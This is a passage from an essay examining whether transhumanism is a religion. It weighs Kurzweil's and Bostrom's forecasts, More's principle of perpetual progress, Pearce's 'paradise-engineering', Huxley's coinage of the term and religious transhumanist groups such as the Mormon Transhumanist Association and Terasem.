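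Sherbert also argues more broadly, following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, that even science depends on an elementary kind of faith, because people who speak always ask others to trust that they are telling the truth. Transhumanists have faith in this sense, but so does everyone else. His more useful point is that people who call a future inevitable may help to bring it about by discouraging others from trying to choose a different one. But this danger exists whether or not they have good evidence for their forecast.

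### Is the forecast itself an act of faith?

In another doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism*, Ross (2019) concluded that Kurzweil holds his forecast for 2045 as "a matter of faith". Ross relied partly on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" argument. Searle imagined a computer that answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. It might convince native speakers that it was a person, but Searle denied that it would understand a word. Kurzweil replied that understanding emerges from complex patterns of activity, in machines as well as brains. Ross objected that calling understanding "emergent" does not explain how it arises.

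The objection is fair, but it barely weakens the prediction. The Singularity depends on what machines can do, and a machine might outperform every human scientist without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Ross's evidence about AI is also out of date. His example of the closest thing to general AI was Sophia, a humanoid robot whose televised conversations were mostly scripted. AI systems have improved so much since 2019 that Sophia's limits no longer count against Kurzweil.

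Even a poorly supported forecast is not necessarily an act of faith in More's sense. It would be one if Kurzweil were determined to keep believing it whatever happened. He named a year, so everyone has a clear way to check whether he was wrong.

In *Transhumanism, Truth and Equality* (2015), the theologian Knut Alfsvåg calls transhumanism "scientism with an eschatology", meaning an excessive trust in science combined with a doctrine about the end of history. He argues that nobody can call a change an improvement without a stable standard of what is better. Transhumanists want to change human beings, including the minds with which they judge what is better. If the standard changes too, he sees no way to tell whether things have improved.

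Bostrom's partial answer, which Ross also describes, is that a change can be good for someone if it happens gradually, they choose it freely at each step, they keep their old abilities alongside the new ones, and it fits their understanding of their own life. People could then judge each step by standards they already have, much as adults can be glad to have outgrown some of their childhood tastes.

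This answer works well for modest enhancements, but less well for the posthumans described in the FAQ, whose experiences and concerns we may be unable to understand. No evidence available today could show that lives we cannot imagine would be better than ours. A transhumanist can reasonably hope they would be, but certainty would be much more like faith than Kurzweil's forecast, which specifies a date.

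### If no prediction is essential

More's general reply to such criticisms is that "no specific predictions" are essential to transhumanism. He says transhumanists share goals and values, but only "very general expectations about continued technological advance". Kurzweil could therefore be wrong about 2045 without transhumanism being wrong.

Making no predictions protects transhumanism from Kurzweil's mistakes, but it also makes the philosophy harder to refute. If transhumanists name no date, they can always say that the technology needs more time. More's theory of knowledge draws on Popper, who admired bold conjectures that risk being proved false. Without predictions, transhumanism runs few such risks. It could still turn out to be wrong, for example if nothing can slow human ageing, but that would be difficult to establish.

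Alfsvåg argues that if transhumanists gave up their more extreme claims, they would be left with the hope that science will go on giving people longer and healthier lives. Hardly anyone opposes that, he says, so the movement would have no reason to exist. This goes too far, because More's goals remain controversial even without a timetable. Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, two of the best-known critics of human enhancement, think that people should not radically redesign themselves even if they can. Transhumanists can disagree with them about this without forecasting anything.

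### The forecasts of 2003

Some of the expectations Bostrom reported in the FAQ are now old enough to check. He wrote that many transhumanists expected superintelligence before 2050, and many of them well before 2033. He cited estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought computers would probably match it within not much more than two decades. The fastest supercomputers passed the higher figure in about 2018. In late 2026 AI systems outperform human specialists on some research problems in mathematics, and the forecast of superintelligence looks far more plausible than it did in 2003. But no publicly known system meets Bostrom's definition, which also requires general wisdom and social skills.

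The forecast for molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic precision, has so far done worse, although Bostrom thought experts disagreed less about it than about superintelligence. He reported a common guess among experts that the first "assembler" would appear around 2018, give or take a decade. An assembler would be a molecular device able to build almost any chemically stable structure, including copies of itself. Nobody is known to have built one by late 2026, but the range runs until 2028, and Bostrom acknowledged that some people expected a longer wait.

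These results show that the forecasts were testable, but not that people held them on good evidence. Bostrom described three routes to superintelligence: copying the brain's learning rules, using genetic algorithms and older AI methods, and uploading a human mind. The developers of today's leading AI systems mainly took another route, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. If superintelligence arrives before 2050, the forecasters will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reasons. The slow progress of nanotechnology does not prove that its supporters relied on faith, because they had detailed engineering calculations and people with evidence can still be too optimistic.

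### Two different distinctions

More told his Mormon audience that the distinction between reason and faith differs from the distinction between religious and non-religious belief. He said that some people support religious beliefs with arguments, such as the simulation argument, and that others hold secular beliefs on faith. As an example of the latter, he cited people who insisted, against the evidence, that Barack Obama was not an American citizen.

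If More is right about this, his case against faith cannot show that transhumanism is not a religion, because a religion whose members had arguments for everything they believed would still be a religion. Likewise, critics who find faith in Kurzweil's forecasts may have shown that he is unreasonable, but not that he is religious.

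## Worship, paradise and religious transhumanists

People often recognise a religion by its services, its clergy and the afterlife it promises. Transhumanists say that their movement has none of these. They are plainly right about services and clergy, at least for the main organisations. Humanity+, for example, holds conferences and ordains no clergy. Whether transhumanists promise a paradise is harder to settle, because several leading ones have described a future that sounds much like heaven.

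### Perpetual progress and the "Idol of Paradise"

More answers with his principle of perpetual progress, the idea that people can keep improving themselves and their societies without ever reaching a final state. He coined the word "extropia" for a goal that recedes as people approach it, and offered it as an alternative to utopia. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he changed his own surname from O'Connor because he wanted "always to improve, never to be static".

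In his talk to Mormon transhumanists, More explained how a process with no end could give life meaning. On what he called the classical view, people grow in order to reach a settled state. On the romantic view, the point is to break up settled states and explore. More wanted people to alternate between the two, repeatedly building a unity in their lives, shattering it and building a better one. He said the process needs a positive direction, since otherwise people would only go round in circles.

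He used the same principle against the philosopher Don Ihde. In 2008 the web magazine *Global Spiral* published an issue by six critics of transhumanism, guest-edited by Tirosh-Samuelson. Ihde's contribution, *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, described four "idols", among them the Idol of Paradise. Ten transhumanists answered in February 2009, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies announced in *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009).

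In his reply, also on the Metanexus site, More wrote that perfection and paradise are ideas "in religious thinking but not in transhumanism". He argued that transhumanists want continual improvement, and that critics confuse this with longing for a state in which nothing could improve further. He also complained that Ihde had cited no transhumanist text.

But Ihde's main criticism was that people want the benefits of a technology without its drawbacks. He took the word "idol" from Francis Bacon, who used it for common errors of thought, so he was not accusing anyone of having a religion. Steroids build muscle but raise the risk of heart problems. Promoters of nuclear power once expected almost free electricity because they had left out the costs of safety and waste. Ihde called this magical thinking because magic in people's fantasies has no trade-offs. People could make the same mistake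 about a future that never stopped improving, so appealing to perpetual progress does not answer his criticism.

More also argued that it is unfair to call belief in a technology magical thinking if the technology is physically possible. This misses the point, because nuclear power is physically possible and people still had fantasies about it. His better reply was that transhumanists write about risk all the time, and he thought they had even taken this too far. He suspected "a kind of magical thinking" only in some Singularitarians, who expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world almost instantly, though he said that they too were well aware of the dangers.

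### Pearce's naturalised heaven

In his 2013 essay, More wrote that readers would have to "search far and wide" for any suggestion of utopia in transhumanist writing, "outside, perhaps," of David Pearce's goal of eliminating all suffering. This exception is a large one, because Pearce co-founded the WTA and the Transhumanist FAQ lists his "paradise-engineering" as one of the currents within transhumanism.

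In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) titled the opening section of his introduction "The Naturalisation of Heaven". He argued that evolution has given people feedback mechanisms that pull them back towards their usual mood, so that even lottery winners soon stop feeling especially happy, and that no political or economic reform can change this because the cause is biological. He therefore proposed changing the biology, first with better drugs and later with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, until no sentient creature can suffer. He expected this to take a thousand years or so, and predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would be "a precisely dateable event".

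Pearce proposed "gradients of bliss", in which every experience would be wonderful but some would be better than others, so people would still have reasons to do one thing and not another. He also expected happiness to be "intensified indefinitely". Only the end of suffering would be final, and life would keep improving after it, as More's principle requires. More treats endless progress and paradise as opposites, but Pearce called this ever-improving future a paradise.

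Bostrom used similar language in the section of the FAQ where he denied that transhumanism is a religion. He said that transhumanists now discussed "unfading bliss" and "godlike intelligence", prospects which once belonged only to religious institutions, as "hypothetical future engineering achievements". The word "hypothetical" matters because religions that have a paradise usually promise it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that success does not depend on any single thing. If people cannot become immortal, they can still live longer in good health.

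A transhumanist paradise would also differ from most religious ones in who gets in. Christians and Muslims have traditionally taught that God judges people by their faith or conduct, whereas the inhabitants of Pearce's future would be happy because of when they were born. Most people who hope for such a future today will die before it arrives, unless cryonics works, so it offers them less comfort than a heaven would.

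Bostrom was franker about perfection in the FAQ than More was. He called it "a vague and treacherous word" and said transhumanists disagreed considerably about what kind of perfection people could or should reach. He also addressed the old complaint, later repeated by Ihde, that heaven would be boring. Bostrom suggested that people who grew bored with a greatly improved world could make themselves more intelligent and discover new things to enjoy, much as humans enjoy mathematics and apes do not. He added, following the writer Ed Regis, that they could end their lives if they wished.

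### Does a religion need a heaven?

Even if More is right that transhumanists promise no perfect final state, transhumanism could still be a religion, because some religions promise no such state either. The ancient Mesopotamians had gods, temples and priests but expected a gloomy underworld, which helps to explain why Gilgamesh, the hero of their best-known epic, looked for a way to avoid death.

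Other believers have hoped for a heaven that keeps getting better. The fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa taught that the soul grows towards God for ever, because God is infinite, and that human perfection consists in this growth. Mormons have a doctrine of eternal progression. More's principle of perpetual progress is therefore closer to some religious hopes than he suggests.

More did see one conflict between his principle and traditional belief in God. He told the Mormon transhumanists that God might be "too limited an idea". Following the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, he described God as a projection of human qualities, such as knowledge and goodness, raised to their maximum. If progress has no limit, he said, people may later improve on their present idea of the maximum. So he wanted to discourage talk of gods in transhumanism, including "becoming like God", a phrase he often heard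 from people with no religion. The objection would not trouble Gregory, who thought God exceeded every idea people could form of him.

### Worship and "cultishness"

The lack of worship is better evidence for More's case, though he has weakened it a little. In the same talk he said that spirituality can include a sense of the sacred, meaning something set apart from the ordinary and "worthy of veneration of some kind". He added that veneration need not involve prayer. People venerate war memorials and great composers in roughly this sense, which falls well short of worship in a church.

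More came closer to a religious custom around 1990, when he suggested that transhumanists consider replacing the Christian calendar with one that began in 1620, the year Bacon published *Novum Organum*, his book on scientific method. But a new calendar is weak evidence of religion. Auguste Comte created one for his Religion of Humanity, while the French revolutionaries introduced one as part of a campaign against the Church. More continued to use the Christian calendar to date his own essays.

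In the FAQ, Bostrom told a reader who wanted to use transhumanism in daily life that it "is not a lifestyle, a religion, or a self-help guide", a denial that critics seldom quote. He said it could no more tell people whom to marry or how to live than membership of Amnesty International could. This goes further than More, who calls transhumanism a philosophy of life. However, the next answer advises readers who want to improve their chances of becoming posthuman to avoid smoking, sign up for cryonics, save money for future treatments, donate to research and help to promote transhumanism. A critic could compare this list to a believer's preparations for the next life, but each item is an ordinary means to an end and might fail, and Bostrom warned that there were "no guarantees of success".

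Transhumanists have been more defensive about how their groups behave. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom wrote that he and Pearce founded the WTA partly to develop a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that had afflicted some earlier gatherings "at least in the eyes of some critics". He put the word in quotation marks and attributed the judgement to other people, so he acknowledged only that the Extropians had looked like a cult to some outsiders. He still considered the problem serious enough to influence the design of a new organisation. The WTA published an academic journal and from 2001 had a constitution and an elected board.

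These reforms made it harder for the movement to depend on one admired leader. But being cultish is different from being religious. Followers of a political party or a business can defer to a leader and cut themselves off from critics, while many religious congregations are democratic and open. Even if the early Extropians had been a cult, transhumanism might still not have been a religion.

### Religious and humanist ancestors

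Bostrom traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. Critics can reply by listing its religious forerunners, most of whom are named in transhumanists' own histories.

The Italian Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* in 1486. In its most famous passage, God tells Adam that he has given him no fixed form, so that Adam may shape himself and either sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the divine. Bostrom quotes part of this speech as a landmark of humanism but does not mention that the speaker is God. More, who does mention it, told his Mormon audience that Pico was a Christian as well as a humanist, and called him a "proto-transhumanist" whose ideas came before the technology to carry them out.

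Fedorov, who wanted people to raise the dead by scientific methods, is a closer match. In More's account, the dead would return in "a self-creating, immortal form" rather than in their old bodies, and humanity would colonise the oceans and space. Bostrom leaves Fedorov out of his histories. More includes him as a precursor but does not say he learned anything from Fedorov.

The most quotable evidence comes from Julian Huxley, who wrote that humanity could transcend itself as a whole and continued, "We need a name for this new belief. Perhaps transhumanism will serve". In the 2005 version of his history, Bostrom gave the source as Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), which would place the word "transhumanism" in a book about religion. He had taken the quotation second-hand from a book by James Hughes. When he reprinted the paper in 2011, he corrected the source to *New Bottles for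 New Wine* (1957), which the FAQ had named in 2003. Critics who rely on the 2005 version therefore have the wrong book and date.

Even with this correction, religion remains part of Huxley's thought, since he called for a religion without revelation. He rejected a personal God and used "religion" to mean people's sense that some things are sacred and the way of life they build around that sense. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* explains that "transhumanism" was another word for what he called "evolutionary humanism", humanity's deliberate effort to transcend itself. He hoped it would lead to a "Fulfillment Society", devoted to developing human potential. Huxley could therefore have called his transhumanism a religion, in a sense close to the functional definitions, without believing in anything supernatural.

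These ancestors don't determine whether transhumanism is a religion now. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, and monks and priests taught at many of the first European universities, but nobody concludes that a modern chemistry department is a religious body. Humanist ancestry doesn't prove that a movement is secular either, as Comte's Religion of Humanity shows. Whether a movement is still religious depends on what its members kept. More and Bostrom kept Pico's idea that people can choose their own form, and they share Fedorov's hope of defeating death, but they dropped Pico's and Fedorov's belief that God had given humanity these tasks.

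### Religious transhumanists

The claim that transhumanism is compatible with religion counts somewhat against the claim that it is a religion. Socialism has had Christian, Jewish, Muslim and atheist followers, which is one reason to class it as a political view. If people of many religions can be transhumanists, transhumanism looks more like socialism than like Islam. This isn't conclusive, because people sometimes have two religions at once. Many Japanese people, for example, take part in both Buddhist and Shinto rites.

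In the FAQ, Bostrom rejected fanaticism, superstition and intolerance but thought that other kinds of religiosity "may well be compatible with transhumanism". He argued on believers' own terms that cryonics need not harm the soul, because frozen human embryos have grown into healthy children, and if those children have souls, freezing did not drive the souls away. He also noted that the Dalai Lama, when asked, had not ruled out reincarnation into a computer.

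Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, cited Bostrom's attempt to work out the core values of transhumanism. The central value was the opportunity to explore "the transhuman and posthuman realms", and its basic conditions were global security, technological progress and wide access. A believer could accept all of these unless their religion forbade such changes to human beings.

More wrote in 2013 that the vast majority of transhumanists had no religion and that Christian transhumanists were very rare. He knew of several Buddhists and more Mormons, though some were only culturally Mormon. He also cited a 2005 pilot study by the sociologist William Bainbridge, which found that people with religious attitudes were less likely to accept transhumanist ideas. Strongly religious people tended to see transhumanism as a competitor to their own beliefs.

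More does not report how many people took part in Bainbridge's study or how strong the correlation was, so the study is only limited evidence. Some strongly religious people see secular humanism and the theory of evolution as competitors too. This counts against an argument critics might make, that two things compete only if they offer the same goods and that transhumanism must therefore be something like a religion. The study is evidence of how believers regard transhumanism, but it offers little evidence about whether they are right.

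Mormons may find it easier to combine their religion with transhumanism because, as More noted, Mormonism does not divide God sharply from man and allows humans to become more godlike. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, teaches that science and technology are among the means God has provided for this. Its members fitted transhumanism into a religion they already had.

The American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt founded Terasem in the early 2000s as a "transreligion", which people can join without leaving their own religion. It teaches that death is optional and that God is technological, and it encourages members to store digital records of their thoughts and memories so that future software can bring them back. Terasem is good evidence that people can build a religion out of transhumanist ideas. But its founders had to add a doctrine of God, which suggests that those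 ideas were not a complete religion on their own. Jordan's proposal that transhumanists should design religions also suggests this.

In his 2013 essay, More allows transhumanists to hold religious beliefs because he considers rationalism only a way of acquiring knowledge. But his initial description of transhumanism includes rejecting the supernatural, which is a conclusion rather than a method. That description rules out a Mormon transhumanist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus.

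More could remove the tension by claiming only that transhumanism requires no supernatural belief, which is enough to support his denial that it is a religion. But he would then have to give up the label "eupraxsophy", which he defines as rejecting the supernatural outright.

In his talk to the Mormon transhumanists, which their website dates to May 2012, he explained why he no longer wanted to keep religion out. He divided transhumanism into the aim of overcoming human limits through technology and the inheritance from humanism, with its emphasis on reason. He thought religious people could adopt the technological aim more easily, because it does not specify whether beliefs should rest on evidence or faith. He admitted that the existence of religious transhumanists proves little, as people can combine almost any two beliefs if they want to.

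His other reasons were personal. He joked that he might be getting soft in his old age, and said that he had met many religious people he liked and would rather they took up transhumanist ideas than not. He found "clear spiritual elements" in transhumanism but did not consider it a religion, because he distinguished spirituality from religion.

In 2012 the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco published an article called "Yes, I am a believer". The futurist David Wood, who had known him for years and respected him, reported in *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) that Prisco's article had "stirred up a hornets' nest of online criticism". Wood invited him to London that July to address a joint meeting of the London Futurists and Humanity+ UK. Prisco's subject was a "New Cosmist religion", named after the Russian movement to which Fedorov had belonged.
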